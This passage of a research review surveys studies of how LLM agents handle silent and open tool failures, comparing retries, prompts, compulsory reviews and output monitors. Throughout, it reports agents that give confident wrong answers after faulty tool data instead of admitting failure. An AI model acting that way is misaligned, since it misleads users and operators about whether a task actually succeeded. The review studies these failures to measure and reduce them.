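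| Type of error | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

When errors persisted across repeated calls, recovery fell by 43 points for open errors but only 10 for silent ones. An agent that suspects nothing has no reason to repeat the call, so it matters less whether a second call would have worked. Recovery from silent errors also had less room to fall because it was already lower.

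Zhu and colleagues count as recovery both finishing the task correctly and stopping sensibly when no route remains. Some of their silent errors, such as a negative number of items in stock, are easier to spot than a brass lamp that should be black. This may be why the warning helped Gemini-3.1-Pro so much. After a transient silent error, the model completed 6.75% of the tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it.

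A program can also repeat every call automatically and use the second reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested this in two settings. When silent errors were transient, agents completed 60.4% of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, compared with 47.6% using the paper's own method. When errors persisted in a record-counting test, agents gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs, compared with 74.0% without repetition. Repeating every call also duplicated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

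Agents seem to make little effort to diagnose whether a fault is transient or persistent, even after an explicit error. Iannillo and colleagues found no such diagnosis in any run they examined. After a failed call, one of their three agent programs usually tried a different tool (68% of cases), while the other two most often made no further call.

### RetryRealistic: what agents report after a fault

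Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied whether agents that don't recover admit it. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives agents real files, databases and command-line programs, along with a local web server. It has 30 tasks, which each need a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Every task has a known correct answer and a planned way around the fault.

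A fault takes effect when the agent first makes a particular call. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six fault types persist. Four agents each ran every task three times with each fault type that suited it, for 2,100 runs with a fault assigned.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one and classified the result as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result), or a fabrication (a confident answer with wrong or unsupported values). Fabrication here includes values the agent didn't invent, such as a correct sum of incomplete data.

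| Agent | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave a confident wrong answer more than three times as often. The type of fault made an even larger difference:

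| Fault | Repeating the call | Correct | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Degraded again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
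| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data is the only error that is clearly silent. The call succeeds, but some rows are missing or the numbers have changed. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, so it reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

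Agents that receive partial data probably give confident wrong answers more than 38.3% of the time. That figure includes all 324 runs assigned this fault, but the fault never triggered in 17 of them and left the output unchanged in another 84. If all the wrong answers came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among those runs was 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues attribute these answers to "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears and builds on it. Partial-data and malformed-output faults took effect in 609 runs, and in 554 of them (91%) the agent repeated the call at most once. Without the 84 unchanged outputs, the share would still be at least 89.5%.

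The study also reports that agents gave confident wrong answers less often after retrying a failing call three or more times (7.0%) than after retrying at most once (20.7%). This doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because the count includes only calls that visibly failed, so runs with partial data tend to fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent did. When access was denied, the rate of confident wrong answers stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

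A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the reply matters. In 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned:

| Reply | Correct | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% |
| Notice that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% |

As in RITE, agents did better when it was clear that they had received nothing than when they received something plausible but wrong. The size of the effect varied by model. With partial data, DeepSeek-V4 gave confident wrong answers in 25% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 37%. With a notice that the data was missing, the rates were 0% and 33%, respectively.

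### Why the recovery rates cannot be averaged

In RITE, an agent that doubts a value can call the producer again and reach a clean source. In this part of RetryRealistic, the same call returns partial data again, so the agent has to find another file, table or service. Only 55 of 609 agents repeated the call, too few to show whether doing so at least made them suspicious.

The overall rates also measure different things. RITE's 32.8% is the success rate after a silent error that every agent received at a fixed point. RetryRealistic's 45.6% covers mostly open failures, which agents met on routes they chose themselves, and includes 118 runs in which the fault never took effect. This rate also depends on the mix of faults, and would be 6.6% with only denied permissions and 60.0% with only timeouts. An average of the two overall rates would therefore not describe any real system. An operator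 would need to know which faults occur in their system and whether they persist.

### Silent data-quality faults under controlled replay

*AgentCheck* compares silent and open faults in a single test. It first runs an agent with working tools and saves every reply, then runs the agent again with the saved replies, changing only one. Its 120 scenarios include 40 with open tool failures and 40 with data-quality faults, in which the changed reply is out of date, conflicts with another tool, answers a different question or is empty without an error.

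Five agent configurations passed 92% of the tool-failure scenarios but only 47.5% of those with data-quality faults. The best, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 29 of the 40 data-quality scenarios, and the weakest, using Llama-3.3-70B, passed 13. Passing means the agent flagged the problem or avoided relying on the bad data, so these rates don't measure task completion. The developers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, with only ten of each type.

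In one scenario, a user asked for the current population of India. The changed reply gave the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, along with the year. The year was the only clue in the reply that the figure was out of date, and an agent had to compare it with the word "current" in the question. Three of the five configurations presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two gave a figure of about 1.43 billion for 2024.

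With Llama-3.3-70B, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from three to all ten. They didn't help with outdated data, where passes went from four to three, because there was no error to trigger a retry. Combining all the tested remedies raised passes from one to seven for empty results, but still didn't help with outdated data.

### Asking the agent to doubt each result

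Zhang and colleagues tried to improve how models notice and re-check wrong tool results with a procedure called State Checker. They instructed the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to take an extra step before using it to consider whether to trust or verify it. If the model decides to verify, the model itself still has to choose which call to make and use the reply.

Claude-Opus-4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 repeated 81 of the silent-error cases with this procedure. All three noticed more errors and refetched more often, and GLM-5.2's refetch rate more than tripled. Success rates rose much less, and Claude-Opus-4.8's did not improve. It is evidently easier to prompt an agent to check a result than to get it to use what it finds. The comparison covers only cases with a planted error, so it doesn't show whether the extra doubt harms runs without one, as an unnecessary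 refresh sometimes did in the household tasks.

Other prompts have had similarly modest effects. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the rate at which they adopted wrong search results from 75.4% to 70.0%. The rate for wrong code executor results fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. When the tool results were correct, the models' accuracy hardly changed.

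Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi got much better results by making the check compulsory. After the agent submitted its first answer, a program always prompted it to review its reasoning and tool use and submit again. With this review, agents solved all 55 problems with a corrupted tool result, compared with 43 of 56 without it. With either of two optional checking tools, they solved about 80%, and they called one tool in only 7 of 54 runs and the other in 19 of 55.

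This success may not carry over to RITE, because the agents could solve the mathematics problems without a tool and the fault was transient. In 11 of the 55 runs with a required review, the agent repeated the same call and received the correct value.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

The Monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built for RetryRealistic relies less on the agent. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. After an error appears in a run, the Monitor reviews each further step and can advise the agent, for example, to stop retrying a call that will never work. It can intervene up to five times.

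When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor checks it mostly with ordinary code:

1. It extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none, it asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task requires a sum, average or count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the tools returned and rejects an answer that differs.
3. It rejects other answers if none of their main values appears in any tool output.
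4. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

An agent can revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct run. An earlier version of the check asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

The full Monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer wrong answers (down 6.9 points) but also fewer correct ones (down 5.7 points). Some of the overall gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. That advice also accounts for most of the overhead, at an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run.

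When tools returned partial data, the Monitor helped much less, reducing confident wrong answers from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without its final language-model check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than having no Monitor. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, largely because its step-by-step review starts only after an error has appeared.

A prompt telling agents never to invent a value had the same weakness. It lowered the overall rate of confident wrong answers to 13.7%, but the rate was 40% when the data was partial. An agent that believes its data is complete can follow this instruction and still be wrong. Written reasoning helped more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, the rate with partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

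### Wrong values that pass the check

A check against tool outputs can detect a number that the agent invented or added up incorrectly, but not a wrong value that a tool returned. In the revenue example, the rows that the agent received add up to 32,000 dollars, so recalculating them confirms the wrong total. The word "brass" and the 35-dollar difference in the lamp exchange would also pass, and so would the outdated census figure.

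A checker needs information beyond the suspect reply to catch such errors. It can query another source or test whether several replies are consistent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* uses the second method for counts. Suppose a shop has 40 small lamps, 12 of them brass. An agent asks for the number of small brass lamps, but the database ignores the finish and returns 40. The checking program then requests the number of small lamps that aren't brass, which is 28, and the number of all small lamps, which is 40. The first two counts should add up to the third, but they add up to 68.

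With this check, the share of wrong answers across seven open models fell from 74.0% to 1.7%, because the program withheld any count that failed. A warning alone left it at 70.1%. But the check didn't supply the correct count. The share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and the agents usually answered that they could not determine the number.

Some errors also pass this check. If the database counts "brass-effect" lamps as brass, it might return 15 brass lamps and 25 others, which still add up to 40. In a test without an agent on six new types of fault, the checking program left 24.5% of the answers wrong, all because of errors that did not break the rule.

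In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) used a program that learns rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On difficult tasks from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, this raised the task completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a follow-up test, the notice had no measurable benefit without the list of tools, and restoring the list raised the rate by 11.4 percentage points.

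The rules detected about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. They caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as a number outside its normal range, but only 6 of 27 errors in plausible text.
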